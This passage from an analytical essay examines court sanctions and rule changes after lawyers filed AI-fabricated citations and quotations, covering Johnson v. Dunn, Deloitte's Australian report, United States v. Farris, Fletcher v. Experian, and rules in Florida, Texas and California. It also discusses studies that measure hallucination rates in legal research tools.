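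Her point about clients is better. Alabama's attorney general's office told her that Lunsford was still its "counsel of choice", so the firm was not going to lose the client over this. In *When AI Policies Fail*, the retired judge Artigliere (2025) puts the firm's income from that client at more than $40 million since 2020, which is more than 8,000 times a $5,000 fine.

In Johnson v. Dunn, Judge Manasco removed all three lawyers from the case and referred them to the state bar. They also had to send her order to their clients, opposing lawyers and judges in every pending case, and to every lawyer at Butler Snow. Removal at least takes away work that a lawyer wants to keep. It can also hurt a client who has done nothing wrong, but Manasco found no hardship because the attorney general had other lawyers ready to take over. A client like Ayinde, who depended on a charity for representation,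 would be much harder to protect.

Butler Snow argued that real cases supported the same legal points. Manasco called that "a stroke of pure luck" and gave no credit for it, since leniency would encourage lawyers who already feel sure of the law to skip checking their citations. Forey had made a similar argument in London, comparing her citations to the wrong label on a tin with the right contents, and the High Court rejected it too.

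### Why the firm escaped

In June 2023, Butler Snow told all its lawyers that language models could produce convincing but false work. Lawyers who wanted to use one for research needed written permission from a practice group leader and had to check the results fully by traditional methods. When the firm gave its lawyers Westlaw's AI tool, CoCounsel, in January 2025, it again told them to verify everything. Reeves admitted that he had known about the restrictions and broken them.

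After Manasco demanded an explanation, Butler Snow reviewed its lawyers' filings since April 2023 in Alabama federal courts and the federal appeals court above them. It also paid a second firm, Morgan Lewis, to repeat the review. Twenty-eight Morgan Lewis lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other fabricated citations and no citations of real but irrelevant sources. Butler Snow promised more training and a procedure for confirming, before filing, that every citation is real, accurate and relevant.

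Manasco found that Butler Snow had acted reasonably and released the firm without sanction. The policy that protected the firm also counted against Reeves, because it showed how many warnings he had ignored.

The result may have depended on the type of motion. Under Rule 11, a court must hold a firm jointly responsible for a violation by its partner or employee unless there are exceptional circumstances. If Reeves had put the same five citations in a motion to dismiss, Butler Snow would have had to show why its case was exceptional. The firm had already told the judge that it accepted responsibility and had asked only that any sanction be modest.

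The review's clean results are reassuring about fabricated citations, but they are little evidence of whether the team had been checking its work. A lawyer who copies a citation from an old brief without opening the case, a habit Lunsford described at the hearing, will usually be copying a real one. One would expect clean results from a team that rarely used ChatGPT, whether or not it verified anything.

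### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, which includes the computer system that automatically penalizes jobseekers who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. The report Deloitte delivered in July 2025 contained false references.

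Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025) reports that an outsider, Christopher Rudge, identified the errors as AI hallucinations. After the department received a media enquiry that mentioned a welfare academic's concerns, one of its deputy secretaries, Tania Rishniw, asked Deloitte for an answer by the end of the day.

Tadros and Karp (2025) reported in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* that the errors in Deloitte's report included three nonexistent academic references and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations put a corrected version on its website on the Friday before a long weekend. Deloitte had removed more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes and rewritten the reference list. Another corrected version replaced it in February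 2026, according to the department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page.

The corrected report disclosed for the first time that Deloitte had used a system based on GPT-4o. According to Briefly's *Deloitte is giving the Australian government a partial refund*, the department had licensed the system and hosted it on its own cloud account. Supplying the system therefore did not protect the department from errors in the output.

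Deloitte repaid the final installment of its fee, just over A$97,000 according to CFO Dive, or about 22% of the contract. It also sent the department's secretary a formal apology (Deloitte, 2025). The firm was responsible because it had made the contract, whereas the courts in *Johnson* and *Lexos* dealt mainly with individual signers.

The A$97,000 refund was much more than checking would have cost. Checking 150 references at ten minutes each would take 25 hours and cost A$7,500 at an assumed rate of A$300 an hour. But Deloitte paid the refund only because someone outside the contract noticed. A firm that considered only those two sums would save money on average by skipping the check whenever the chance of exposure was below about 8%. Damage to the firm's reputation raises the cost of exposure, perhaps by a lot. But a consultant's report has no opposing lawyer with a reason to look up every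 source, so exposure is probably less likely than in court.

It is unclear whether the department now requires consultants to verify their references. A client could ask for a signed statement of who checked the references, along with copies of the passages relied on. It could also withhold the last payment until its own staff had checked a sample of them.

### What would change what people do

Butler Snow's permission rule worked only if lawyers asked. Lunsford, who would have received his group's requests, said he had never received one. That would have been true whether nobody was using ChatGPT or lawyers were using it without asking. The AI ban at Joe's firm in *Lexos* had a similar weakness because it didn't check work from outside the firm.

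A rule that applies only when someone uses AI will also miss people who don't realize they are using it. Forey eventually suggested that she might have relied on AI-generated summaries in search results without knowing what they were. The court had no evidence that her fake cases came from these summaries, but they are common enough that a policy has to allow for them. It is simpler to require a check of every citation, whatever its origin.

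Training helps people who don't know about fabricated citations or don't know how to look up a case. Forey could have searched the National Archives' free website. More training would probably have done little for Reeves, who already knew the risk and the firm's rules.

At Butler Snow, as in *Lexos*, nobody had the job of checking citations. A firm can fix this by naming a checker for each filing and making clear that the job includes citations added by partners. The checker also needs time, so partners have to stop changing the citations some hours before the deadline.

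A record makes it harder to skip checking unnoticed. For each citation, the checker could enter their name, the date, where they opened the source and the passage that supports the sentence. One of Reeves's additions was *Wilson v. Jackson*, with a Westlaw number. That number leads to a maritime injury case with nothing about depositions, so anyone who looked it up would have had no passage to enter. If the person filing the document had refused to file it until the record was complete, the citation would not have reached the court.

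People can fill in such a record without opening the sources, so someone has to test it. If a firm audits a random 5% of its filings and a lawyer invents the record for 20 filings in a year, the chance that at least one of them is audited is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An auditor who asks to see the supporting passages can catch the lawyer even if every citation happens to be correct, whereas a court usually learns that work went unchecked only after someone notices a false citation.

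This argument rests on how the failures happened, and direct evidence that such records reduce errors would be more valuable. But the records at least take little time to try. Completing one for the five false citations in *Johnson* would have taken less than an hour, compared with the review afterward by twenty-eight lawyers.

### Should a written policy protect a firm?

There is a reasonable case for sparing Butler Snow. It had warned its staff early, one of its partners broke the rules, and it spent heavily on finding out whether he or his colleagues had done so before. If firms face the same penalty whatever they do, they have less reason to take precautions, and a firm that expects punishment may be reluctant to search its old filings for more errors. To sanction the firm, Manasco also had to find something equivalent to bad faith, which was hard to show when the firm had been trying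 to prevent the problem.

But Manasco relied heavily on what the firm had written and on what it did after Johnson's lawyers caught the errors. The firm's policy before then made practice group leaders the gatekeepers for AI research, and Lunsford was one of them. Manasco found that he made no effort to verify his team's filings and did not ask anyone else to. It is hard to see how the firm's controls were working in his group when he was the person in charge of applying them. Butler Snow also had no policy on whose names went in a signature block, and told the judge it still needed to make clear that junior lawyers must verify what they sign.

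I think sparing the firm rewarded compliance on paper to some extent, although the expensive investigation was more than paperwork. Other courts have gone further. Outer Temple Chambers describes an Abu Dhabi case in which the judge drew on *Ayinde* and made the law firm itself pay wasted costs. California has proposed rules aimed at supervisors.

A better approach would be to hold the firm responsible by default, as Rule 11 does, and reduce the penalty if it can produce records of checks made before the error came to light. A policy document alone would then do little to reduce the penalty. Small offices could meet this standard too, because they can keep a dated list of citations and supporting passages without an AI committee. With such records, Butler Snow could have shown the judge whether anyone in Lunsford's group had been opening the cases, which she could not learn from 2,400 correct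 citations.

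## United States v. Farris: errors from a specialist legal tool

In *United States v. Farris*, which the Sixth Circuit decided on April 3, 2026, the lawyer had used CoCounsel, the AI assistant that Thomson Reuters sells through Westlaw, and his briefs still contained invented quotations. The false citations in *Lexos* and *Johnson v. Dunn* came from ChatGPT. An obvious remedy for such errors is to give lawyers a tool connected to real cases, as Butler Snow had already done with CoCounsel.

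John Farris pleaded guilty in a federal court in Kentucky. The trial judge increased his offense level under the Sentencing Guidelines because he had played a leading role in drug trafficking, and Farris appealed. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, said he had never been disciplined in his 40-year career.

### Six hours of work on an unchecked draft

Howe told a staff member to upload documents from the trial court to CoCounsel and have it draft the opening brief. He then worked on the draft for six hours, and prepared the reply brief the same way. His office had acquired CoCounsel in August 2025. He had never used it like this for an appeal and admitted he wasn't familiar with it.

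The judges first became suspicious because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". When they read the opening brief, they found three quotations that do not appear in the sources cited:

- The brief quoted the commentary to the Sentencing Guidelines on when "mere presence or knowledge" makes someone a participant in a crime. The commentary doesn't contain the sentence.
- It quoted *United States v. Washington* as holding that "simply facilitating the offense" is not enough, and described the case as one in which the court had reversed an increase like Farris's. In fact the court had upheld it.
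- It quoted *United States v. Anthony* as finding no evidence that the defendant directed or supervised anyone. Anthony had conceded that he did. The court ruled for him on a narrow question of counting that had nothing to do with Farris's appeal.

The judges searched for similar wording elsewhere and found none, so Howe had probably not just attached real quotations to the wrong cases.

All three sources exist, so checking only that they were real would have missed the errors, while opening them would have exposed every one. At ten minutes per source, this would have added half an hour to the six hours Howe spent improving the draft. The court's show-cause order eventually made him do this check by requiring a copy of every authority he had cited and an explanation of any discrepancy. He then admitted that AI had produced the quotations and that he had not adequately checked the draft.

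### The court's reasoning

The Sixth Circuit faulted Howe for being unfamiliar with CoCounsel. It held that lawyers should not use technology without knowing how it can contribute to mistakes, "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers." It cited the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 for the risks of AI in general, and a Stanford study of Westlaw and Lexis products for the risks of specialist tools.

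The judges also faulted Howe for leaving "staff", rather than a lawyer, to supervise the AI's work. They cited Model Rule 5.3, which requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that nonlawyer assistants act consistently with the lawyer's own professional duties. The more plausible reading is that a paralegal can look up citations, but a lawyer has to decide what needs checking and review the result. Nobody in Howe's office seems to have done either. A stricter reading might stop lawyers from relying on paralegals to check citations, which would be a big change for many firms.

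It also didn't help Howe that his cases were real, because his failure to check had still put false quotations and misleading arguments before the court. This seems right. Looking up a fake case reveals that it doesn't exist, but a judge who confirmed only that *Washington* was a real case would have become more confident in the brief.

The court did not fine Howe, but it denied him payment for the appeal and removed him from the case. It also referred him to its chief judge for possible discipline and sent the opinion to the trial court and the Kentucky Bar Association. The judges credited him for answering promptly and candidly.

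Farris got a new lawyer and a new briefing schedule. Howe had filed the opening brief on October 21, 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1572* (2026), so Farris had lost more than five months. He kept his appeal, but the Alabama Supreme Court dismissed a family's appeal over a trust because their lawyer had cited nonexistent cases, according to Smyth's *Would you hire the lawyer who just got sanctioned for using AI?* (2026).

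### What the Stanford study found

Specialist research tools usually rely on retrieval-augmented generation. The system searches a database for documents related to the question and passes them to a language model, which writes an answer from them. This should reduce invented cases, because the model no longer has to recall case law from training. But the answer can still be wrong if the search returns the wrong documents or the model misreads relevant ones.

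In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three such tools on 202 legal questions, which they had registered publicly before starting. Eighty were general research questions, and 70 concerned particular courts or recent changes in the law. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a mistaken assumption. The researchers entered the questions by hand and graded each answer. Another grader independently rescored 48 answers and agreed with the original grades 85.4% of the time.

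An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained anything false or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. Refusals counted as incomplete, as did answers that gave no citations for their main claims.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 19% | 62% | 17% |

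GPT-4, working without a database, hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). So retrieval helped, but the last row of the table makes Ask Practical Law AI look better than it was. It gave a complete answer to fewer than 40% of the questions, and nearly half of those answers were wrong. Westlaw's tool also had more chances to make a mistake because it wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

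Many of the errors resemble the ones in Howe's briefs. Westlaw's tool cited *Doo v. Packwood* as finding a land-use restriction potentially unenforceable, but the appeals court had reversed that finding. Magesh and colleagues found that faulty reasoning contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations, often when the search had found relevant documents. Poor searching was the most common cause for Lexis+ AI, contributing to 47% of its hallucinations.

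These rates don't measure how often lawyers get bad answers in ordinary work, because the researchers chose difficult questions to test the suppliers' claim that they had solved the problem. The rates are also old. The researchers ran the tests between March and May 2024, more than a year before Howe's office acquired CoCounsel, and did not test its drafting. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution for this reason and notes that both companies disputed the findings. Thomson Reuters said its internal tests showed a lower rate.

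Current products are probably better than Westlaw's 2024 tool, which appeared to run on GPT-4, because the best 2026 models invent far fewer citations even without retrieval. But no newer independent error rate for the Westlaw or Lexis products seems to be public. Recent research on legal retrieval, such as *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), uses other material, including questions on EU data protection law.

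Court cases can't fill this gap because nobody knows how many accurate briefs CoCounsel has helped to write, but they suggest that Howe's experience was not unique. Demir cites *Mercante v. Tarzia*, an October 2026 case in New York in which someone admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

### Asking for citations and permitting doubt

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, which Zain Naboulsi published in November 2026, found that models fabricate more legal citations when a prompt asks for sources. He also tested whether permission to express doubt has the opposite effect. He registered his hypotheses in advance and wrote 900 questions on US federal cases, scientific papers and medical research. A third of the questions had well-known sources as answers, a third had obscure ones, and a third had no real source.

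Twelve open-weight models answered every question four times, giving 43,200 responses. One prompt contained only the question, and another also asked for at least two citations. A third told the model to admit uncertainty rather than guess at a source. The fourth asked for a long answer without mentioning sources, to test whether requests for citations increase fabrication only because they produce longer answers.

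The table shows the share of responses with at least one fabricated citation:

| Type of question | Question only | Citations requested | Doubt permitted | Long answer requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known source | 16% | 45% | 11% | 14% |
| Obscure source | 29% | 51% | 8% | 30% |
| No real source | 55% | 61% | 14% | 68% |

These averages include three "base" models, which lack the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant and which rarely cited anything. In the nine models with further training, asking for citations raised the estimated rate from 34% to 74%, while asking for a long answer raised it only to 45%. Length therefore explains some of the increase but not most.

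Giving the models permission to express doubt reduced fabrication for all three types of question. On legal questions, the average fell from about 18% to 8%. This was partly because the models cited less often, with the share of responses containing a citation falling from 68% to 32%. A lawyer would therefore probably lose some real sources too. The size of the effect varied a lot between models.

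It is hard to say how far this applies to CoCounsel, because the models were fairly small and none could search a database. Naboulsi used another AI system to classify most of the citations, and about a fifth of those it called fabricated were not. More importantly for *Farris*, his figures count only citations to works that don't exist, so a false quotation from *Washington* would not have been counted. Adding a sentence that permits doubt still seems worth trying because it takes almost no effort, but it doesn't replace reading the cases.

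### When the needed authority is missing

Howe needed a decision reversing an increase like Farris's on similar facts. If none existed, a good research tool should have reported that. Text-generating models often fail to do this, as Demir's multiple-choice test showed in October 2026.

Gemini 3.8 Flash did best of the six, but it still picked a holding in 38% of the questions where "none of these" was the right answer. The full test had 5,314 questions built from real court opinions. Where Demir removed the correct holding, he replaced it with a similar one from another case, so the wrong choice could look plausible.

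He also tested four "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. Jev, the most cautious, wrongly picked a holding in 30% of the questions where none was correct. But it chose "none of these" in 26% of the questions where the correct holding was available, compared with 4% for Gemini. A lawyer using Jev would see fewer wrong holdings but miss more correct ones.

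Combining two models worked better. On its own, Gemini chose a wrong holding in 18.4% of all questions. When Demir accepted its answer only if a decision model from Perplexity agreed, that fell to 9.4%, but the share of questions sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. That is about 1.1 extra lookups for each wrong citation avoided. The second model is therefore worthwhile if a wrong citation is even slightly worse than an extra lookup, and in court it is far worse, as Howe's case shows.

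This is still a multiple-choice test that lists "none of these" as an option, a reminder that a model drafting a brief doesn't get. But a research tool can search for what it needs. The Lexis and Westlaw tools in the Stanford study often corrected mistaken assumptions in questions, though not always. When the researchers asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI offered a real case by a different judge.

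### What the toolmaker owes

*Farris* settles what Howe owed the court. It leaves open whether Thomson Reuters owes anything to Howe or to other lawyers who buy CoCounsel.

The suppliers have encouraged lawyers to trust these tools. Magesh and colleagues collected examples from 2023 and 2024. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which created CoCounsel and now belongs to Thomson Reuters, said the product "does not make up facts". A Thomson Reuters executive said retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

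The LexisNexis claim could be true if it means only that the links lead to real documents. The answer about Judge Wilgarten was hallucination-free by that standard. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes the more useful test of whether the cited authority supports the particular claim, given the court, date and stage of the case. The three authorities in Howe's briefs would fail that test.

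Accuracy percentages can also mislead if readers don't know whether they count claims or whole answers. Thomson Reuters' *When AI hallucinations hit the courtroom* advertises "95%+ accuracy rates" for tools built on curated legal databases. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* reports figures for both claims and whole answers. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, about 40% of answers that make ten claims will contain at least one error.

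Suppliers have since emphasized checking more. A month after *Farris*, Thomson Reuters (2026) wrote that a lawyer should be able to verify everything CoCounsel produces before signing it. The company has also rebuilt CoCounsel and calls the result "fiduciary-grade", according to the law firm Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. A fiduciary is normally someone with a legal duty to put another person's interests first. Thomson Reuters defines the phrase partly by whether lawyers can trace each citation to a source they can open. Traceable citations make checking faster, but lawyers still have to check the output themselves.

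A supplier's advertising does not usually settle who pays for a mistake, because software contracts commonly exclude any promise that the output is accurate and limit what the supplier has to pay, often to the fees for a fixed period. Under such terms, a lawyer who lost a client might recover only a year's subscription, even if the client was worth many times more. It is unclear whether any lawyer has sued a legal research supplier over an invented quotation. A lawyer in Howe's position would have a hard case, because the supplier could argue that he had a professional duty to check the output and that checking would have prevented the loss.

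Economists who study accident law often argue that a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. For invented quotations, that is probably the supplier of the legal tool. Suppose lawyers use a tool to draft 10,000 briefs a year, each with ten quotations, and spend a minute checking each quotation. The checking would take almost 1,700 hours a year. The supplier already has the full text of the cases, so it could build a search once and use it to flag any quotation whose exact words don't appear in them.

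The argument is weaker for misstated holdings. A supplier could probably check automatically whether the court in *Washington* upheld or reversed a sentence. But recognizing that *Anthony* was decided on an irrelevant point requires knowing what Farris's appeal was about, which Howe was better placed to judge. The supplier also doesn't see the final brief. Howe spent six hours changing CoCounsel's draft, and in another case the lawyer's changes might introduce the error. Software that checks finished documents could help, but only if someone runs it on the version filed in court.

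Lawyers might also check less if they could make a supplier pay for mistakes. That risk is limited because a supplier can't take over a referral to the bar or restore a client's trust. A supplier facing large claims might also make its tool refuse more questions. Ask Practical Law AI already failed to give a complete answer to 62% of questions in 2024, and lawyers who get too few answers may go back to ChatGPT.

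It would make sense to leave the signer's duty to the court as it is and make suppliers responsible to their customers for specific, testable promises. For example, a contract could require the tool to match every quotation against its source, and make the supplier pay an agreed sum if the tool presents invented words as a quotation. The lawyer would remain responsible for deciding whether a case supports the argument.

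Suppliers should also let outsiders measure their tools' error rates. The Sixth Circuit expects lawyers to know what errors their tools make, but Magesh and colleagues found that no legal AI company had published the information lawyers would need for this. The companies also restricted access to their products far more than the makers of general-purpose models did, which made independent testing slow and expensive. Howe could have learned from the court's reading list that CoCounsel needed checking, but he had no way to look up how often its drafts misquote a case.

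## Fletcher v. Experian and Florida's Rule 2.515: whether a special rule is needed

The Sixth Circuit disciplined Howe without a rule written for AI. The Fifth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, had considered such a rule and decided it didn't need one. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court instead required everyone who signs a court filing to vouch for the citations in it, whether or not AI supplied them.

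### The certificate the Fifth Circuit dropped

After *Mata*, the Fifth Circuit appointed three judges to study AI in court filings. They proposed Rule 32.3, under which lawyers and self-represented litigants would certify either that they had used no generative AI to prepare a document, or that a human had checked the AI-generated text for accuracy. The court received thirteen public comments. Many commenters argued that existing rules, including Rule 11, already required lawyers to give courts accurate information. The court dropped the proposal and posted a notice reminding lawyers to review all their filings.

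The proposed certificate had a serious gap, because a lawyer who chose the first option would have promised nothing about checking. Cooper, the local counsel in *Lexos*, didn't know that Seth had used ChatGPT. He could have certified in good faith that nobody had used AI and still filed the same false citations.

### Hersh's brief and her answers

*Fletcher v. Experian* was an appeal about sanctions. Robert Fletcher said someone had stolen his identity and opened a car finance account in his name. The trial judge found that Fletcher's lawyer, Shawn Jaffer, had barely investigated the claim before suing, and ordered Jaffer and his firm to pay about $33,000 of the other side's legal fees. Jaffer appealed, and Heather Hersh, a lawyer at his firm, signed his reply brief.

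In December 2025, the court sent Hersh a list of 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. The brief attributed one of the quotations to an opponent's brief and the other 15 to real decisions, including four to *Fox v. Vice*, a Supreme Court case on legal fees. Hersh's brief also described *Lewis v. Brown & Root* as reversing a sanction that the court had upheld. It claimed that nobody had served a formal Rule 11 motion, although the lender Bridgecrest had served one.

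When the judges asked Hersh how she had verified the brief, she said she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases" and didn't mention AI. The judges did not find this answer credible and sent more questions. She then named six sources, two of which were AI products. According to Elrod, the court's chief judge, the judges searched the case summaries on three of the others and found none of the false quotations. The sixth, Google Scholar, doesn't publish summaries.

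Hersh eventually admitted using AI, but only to organize her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The court didn't believe her and found that AI had drafted much or all of the brief. Because she never described any checking, the court concluded that she had done none.

On February 18, 2026, the court ordered Hersh to pay $2,500. Elrod wrote that the penalty would probably have been lighter if Hersh had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. Under an earlier Fifth Circuit decision, a reprimand may be enough when misconduct is unintentional, is a first offense, and has already led to an apology. These factors did not help Hersh. In June 2025, a magistrate judge had found that she acted recklessly in another case and warned her that similar conduct would likely lead to a fine.

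Her evasiveness therefore cost her at most $2,500, a weak financial incentive to be honest. The Sixth Circuit arguably punished Howe more severely, even though he answered candidly. The public finding that she misled the court may well hurt her more than the fine, but a lawyer comparing the two cases could reasonably doubt that candor helps much.

### Were the existing rules enough?

Existing rules gave the Fifth Circuit enough power to punish Hersh. Rule 11 applies only in trial courts, so the judges relied on Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 46(c), which allows discipline for "conduct unbecoming a member of the bar", and on their inherent power to sanction abuse of the judicial process. Neither requires proof that a lawyer used AI.

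The court had rejected the certificate partly because it thought existing rules would deter misuse of AI. But in *Fletcher*, it described the problem as "getting worse—not better" and listed eleven decisions from trial courts in its region about lawyers who had filed hallucinated material.

This doesn't show that a certificate would have worked better. The Eastern District of Texas already had a local rule on AI when it reported a growing number of filings with unverified AI content and planned to revise the rule from December 2025, according to JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*. At least one other federal trial court in Texas requires lawyers to certify AI use on a brief's first page, so lawyers in the region face varying requirements even though the appeals court adopted none.

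Hersh's own history also makes it hard to believe that a signed assurance would have made her open the cases. In June 2025, she swore in the other case that her firm had taken steps to reinforce diligence, candor and compliance with court rules. She filed the Fletcher brief about three months later.

Existing rules also give judges wide discretion over who suffers for a defective brief. Jaffer won his appeal despite Hersh's brief. ComplexDiscovery's *California lawmakers have days to decide* describes a different outcome in *Guerra Quezada v. United States*, which the Fifth Circuit decided in August 2026. The judges could not find a quotation attributed to a 1922 Supreme Court case, either in that opinion or in any other. They refused to consider the two clients' due process claims, partly because the case citations were "systematically defective". They took no action against the lawyers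 and never mentioned AI.

### Florida's rule on signatures

Several regional trial courts in Florida had ordered people to disclose AI use in their filings and certify that the contents were accurate. The Supreme Court of Florida, in *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026), called these orders reasonable but objected to the "patchwork" they had created. It replaced them with a statewide rule.

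Anyone who signed a Florida court filing already represented that they had read it, that there were good grounds to support it, and that they were not filing it to cause delay. Since June 15, 2026, Rule 2.515(d)(2) has required signers to represent also that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited." If a judge finds otherwise, the judge must give the signer notice and a chance to respond before imposing sanctions. The judge may then issue a reprimand, hold the signer in contempt, strike the document, dismiss the case, order payment of costs and attorneys' fees, or impose "other sanctions". The rule also applies to people without lawyers, who may find it much harder to check a citation.

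Florida courts may no longer impose their own requirements to disclose AI use or certify accuracy, whether by local order, policy or individual practice. They can still warn people about AI and regulate how their own staff use it.

The new promise doesn't mention AI, although the court's opinion makes clear that AI prompted it. The court didn't directly explain why, but the wording fits its aim of one rule for all filings. A rule that applies only to AI has to define AI, and enforcing it requires evidence that someone used AI. The Fifth Circuit asked two rounds of questions to try to find out what Hersh had done, and the Nebraska Supreme Court never learned where the fictitious cases in *State v. Smith* came from. Under Florida's rule, a judge can look up the citation to see whether the signer's promise was true.

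One weakness of the Florida wording is that it qualifies the promise about good grounds with "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief" but doesn't qualify the promise about citations. If the wording is read literally, a lawyer who checks every case and then mistypes a page number has broken that promise. This may not matter much in practice, because judges don't have to impose a sanction.

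The other weakness is that "accurately cited" could mean only that the case name and reference are correct. Most of Hersh's false quotations might pass that test, since she attached them to real cases. A Florida judge could read the phrase more broadly or rely on the separate requirement of good grounds. The rule would still be better if it mentioned quotations and holdings.

### Four ways to write the duty

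Courts and legislatures have used four basic designs, sometimes in combination.

| Design | What the signer must do | What a court can prove |
|---|---|---|
| General duty, as in Rule 11 | Make a reasonable inquiry before signing | That the inquiry was inadequate; a false citation is strong evidence |
| Disclosure of AI use | State whether AI helped prepare the document | That the statement was false, if the court can trace the AI use |
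| Certification of checking | Check the citations and say so | That the signer did not check, even if every citation is correct |
| Certification of accuracy | Promise that the citations are real and accurate | That the promise was false, by comparing a citation with its source |

Disclosure is the weakest of these on its own, because a lawyer can truthfully disclose using ChatGPT and still file its output unchecked. It might still help a judge decide which briefs to check. Suppose lawyers file 1,000 briefs and use AI for 600 of them. If 5% of the AI-assisted briefs and 1% of the others contain a false citation, 34 briefs contain one. A judge who checks only the 600 that disclose AI use will find 30 of the 34.

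But the lawyers who don't check AI output may also be the ones who don't disclose using it. If half of the lawyers with bad AI-assisted briefs don't disclose, the judge finds only 15 of those briefs. If almost everyone uses AI and discloses it, the judge is back to checking almost every brief.

The text of Florida's rule requires lawyers to certify only a result, not that they checked their citations. People often treat these two certifications as the same. State Bar of Wisconsin's *Ethics Watch*, for example, describes the rule as a representation that the lawyer "verified legal authorities". A lawyer who copies a correct citation from an old brief without opening the case can truthfully make the Florida certification, but could not truthfully certify having checked the citation.

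A certification that citations are accurate is easier to enforce, because the judge only needs to check the source. A certification that the lawyer checked them addresses the habit that produces errors, and a lawyer who hasn't done the work has to lie to sign it. However, a judge needs a confession or records of the work to show that nobody checked a correct citation. It makes sense to require both certifications, as Texas has proposed.

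### The Texas proposal

In June 2026, the Supreme Court of Texas proposed in *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) that a signature would mean the signer has "reviewed the filing and verified its accuracy". This would include verifying that "the legal citations, quotations, and holdings are not fabricated". The equivalent rule for appeals also covers citations to the record of the case. Hersh's brief would clearly have violated it.

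The existing Texas rule had a bigger gap than the federal one. It forbade papers only if they were groundless and also brought in bad faith or to harass someone. A lawyer who sincerely believed ChatGPT's cases were real could argue that he hadn't acted in bad faith. The new version would forbid a groundless filing whatever the motive. Texas judges already had some power to act under a state statute closer to federal Rule 11. Still, the case for changing the rule was stronger there than in the Fifth Circuit.

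The available penalties resemble Florida's but have more limits. They must be proportionate, and before holding a signer in contempt, striking a filing or dismissing a case, a judge must try something milder or explain why it would not be enough.

An official comment says the rule is not meant to govern disputes about how to interpret existing cases. This exception is sensible because lawyers often disagree about how far a decision extends, and an opponent could otherwise turn any such disagreement into an accusation of fabrication. The exception could be hard to apply in borderline cases, though. Describing *Lewis* as reversing a sanction is false, but a lawyer who overstates a narrow holding might claim to be interpreting it.

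The court accepted comments until September 1 and expected the changes to take effect on October 1, 2026. In early September, the Supreme Court of Texas' *Rules Advisories* listed only the preliminary approval, and Demir still described the rule as a proposal in October. It is unclear whether the court has since adopted it.

### The ABA's opinion and California's conduct rules

The American Bar Association took the general approach in Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. The opinion interprets the ABA's Model Rules and is advisory, since each state sets its own binding rules. Under its main passage on checking, quoted in Midpage's *Public Comment on Proposed Amendments to the California Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026), a lawyer who relies on AI output without "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review" could violate the duty of competence. The appropriate amount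 depends on the tool and the task.

This flexibility is reasonable for much legal work. A lawyer who asks for ideas about questioning a witness can discard the bad ones, so checking each against a source would waste time. But the flexibility gives weak guidance for citations in a brief. Someone using CoCounsel could conclude that a specialist tool needs less checking than ChatGPT, and Howe's case shows how badly that can turn out.

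California's proposed changes are more specific. In August 2025, the state's Supreme Court asked the State Bar to consider moving parts of its advisory AI guidance into the Rules of Professional Conduct. State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out the version that its ethics committee approved for a second round of comments in June 2026:

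- **Candor (rule 3.3):** Lawyers must verify that authorities they cite to a court exist and are accurate, and that none is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context".
- **Competence (rule 1.1):** Lawyers must exercise professional judgment over what they put into AI and what comes out, and must also verify authorities they cite to clients or other parties.
- **Supervision (rules 5.1 and 5.3):** Managers must make reasonable efforts to set internal AI policies, and lawyers must instruct and supervise nonlawyer staff in using the technology.
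- **Communication and confidentiality (rules 1.4 and 1.6):** Lawyers must consider what to tell clients about their use of AI, and whether a tool could expose client information.

The committee revised the parts on competence, communication and confidentiality after the first round, but left the others unchanged. All of the changes are to the rules' official comments, which help courts and lawyers interpret the rules but are not a basis for discipline in California. The duty about what lawyers tell clients is a useful addition because judges and opponents don't normally see legal memos.

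The second comment period closed on August 6, 2026. In October, Demir listed the amendments as not yet adopted, and they need the California Supreme Court's approval.

### California's new statute

California's governor signed *Senate Bill No. 574* (2026) on September 30, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill forbids lawyers to delegate the practice of law to generative AI. Under the text as last amended in August, a lawyer who uses generative AI must take reasonable steps to verify its output and disclose the use to the court "for all documents submitted".

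The bill doesn't define "the court" or specify how to disclose AI use. ComplexDiscovery notes that it is unclear whether the duty applies to California lawyers in federal court. Because AI is built into ordinary legal research, most filings may carry the same statement, and judges would learn very little from it.

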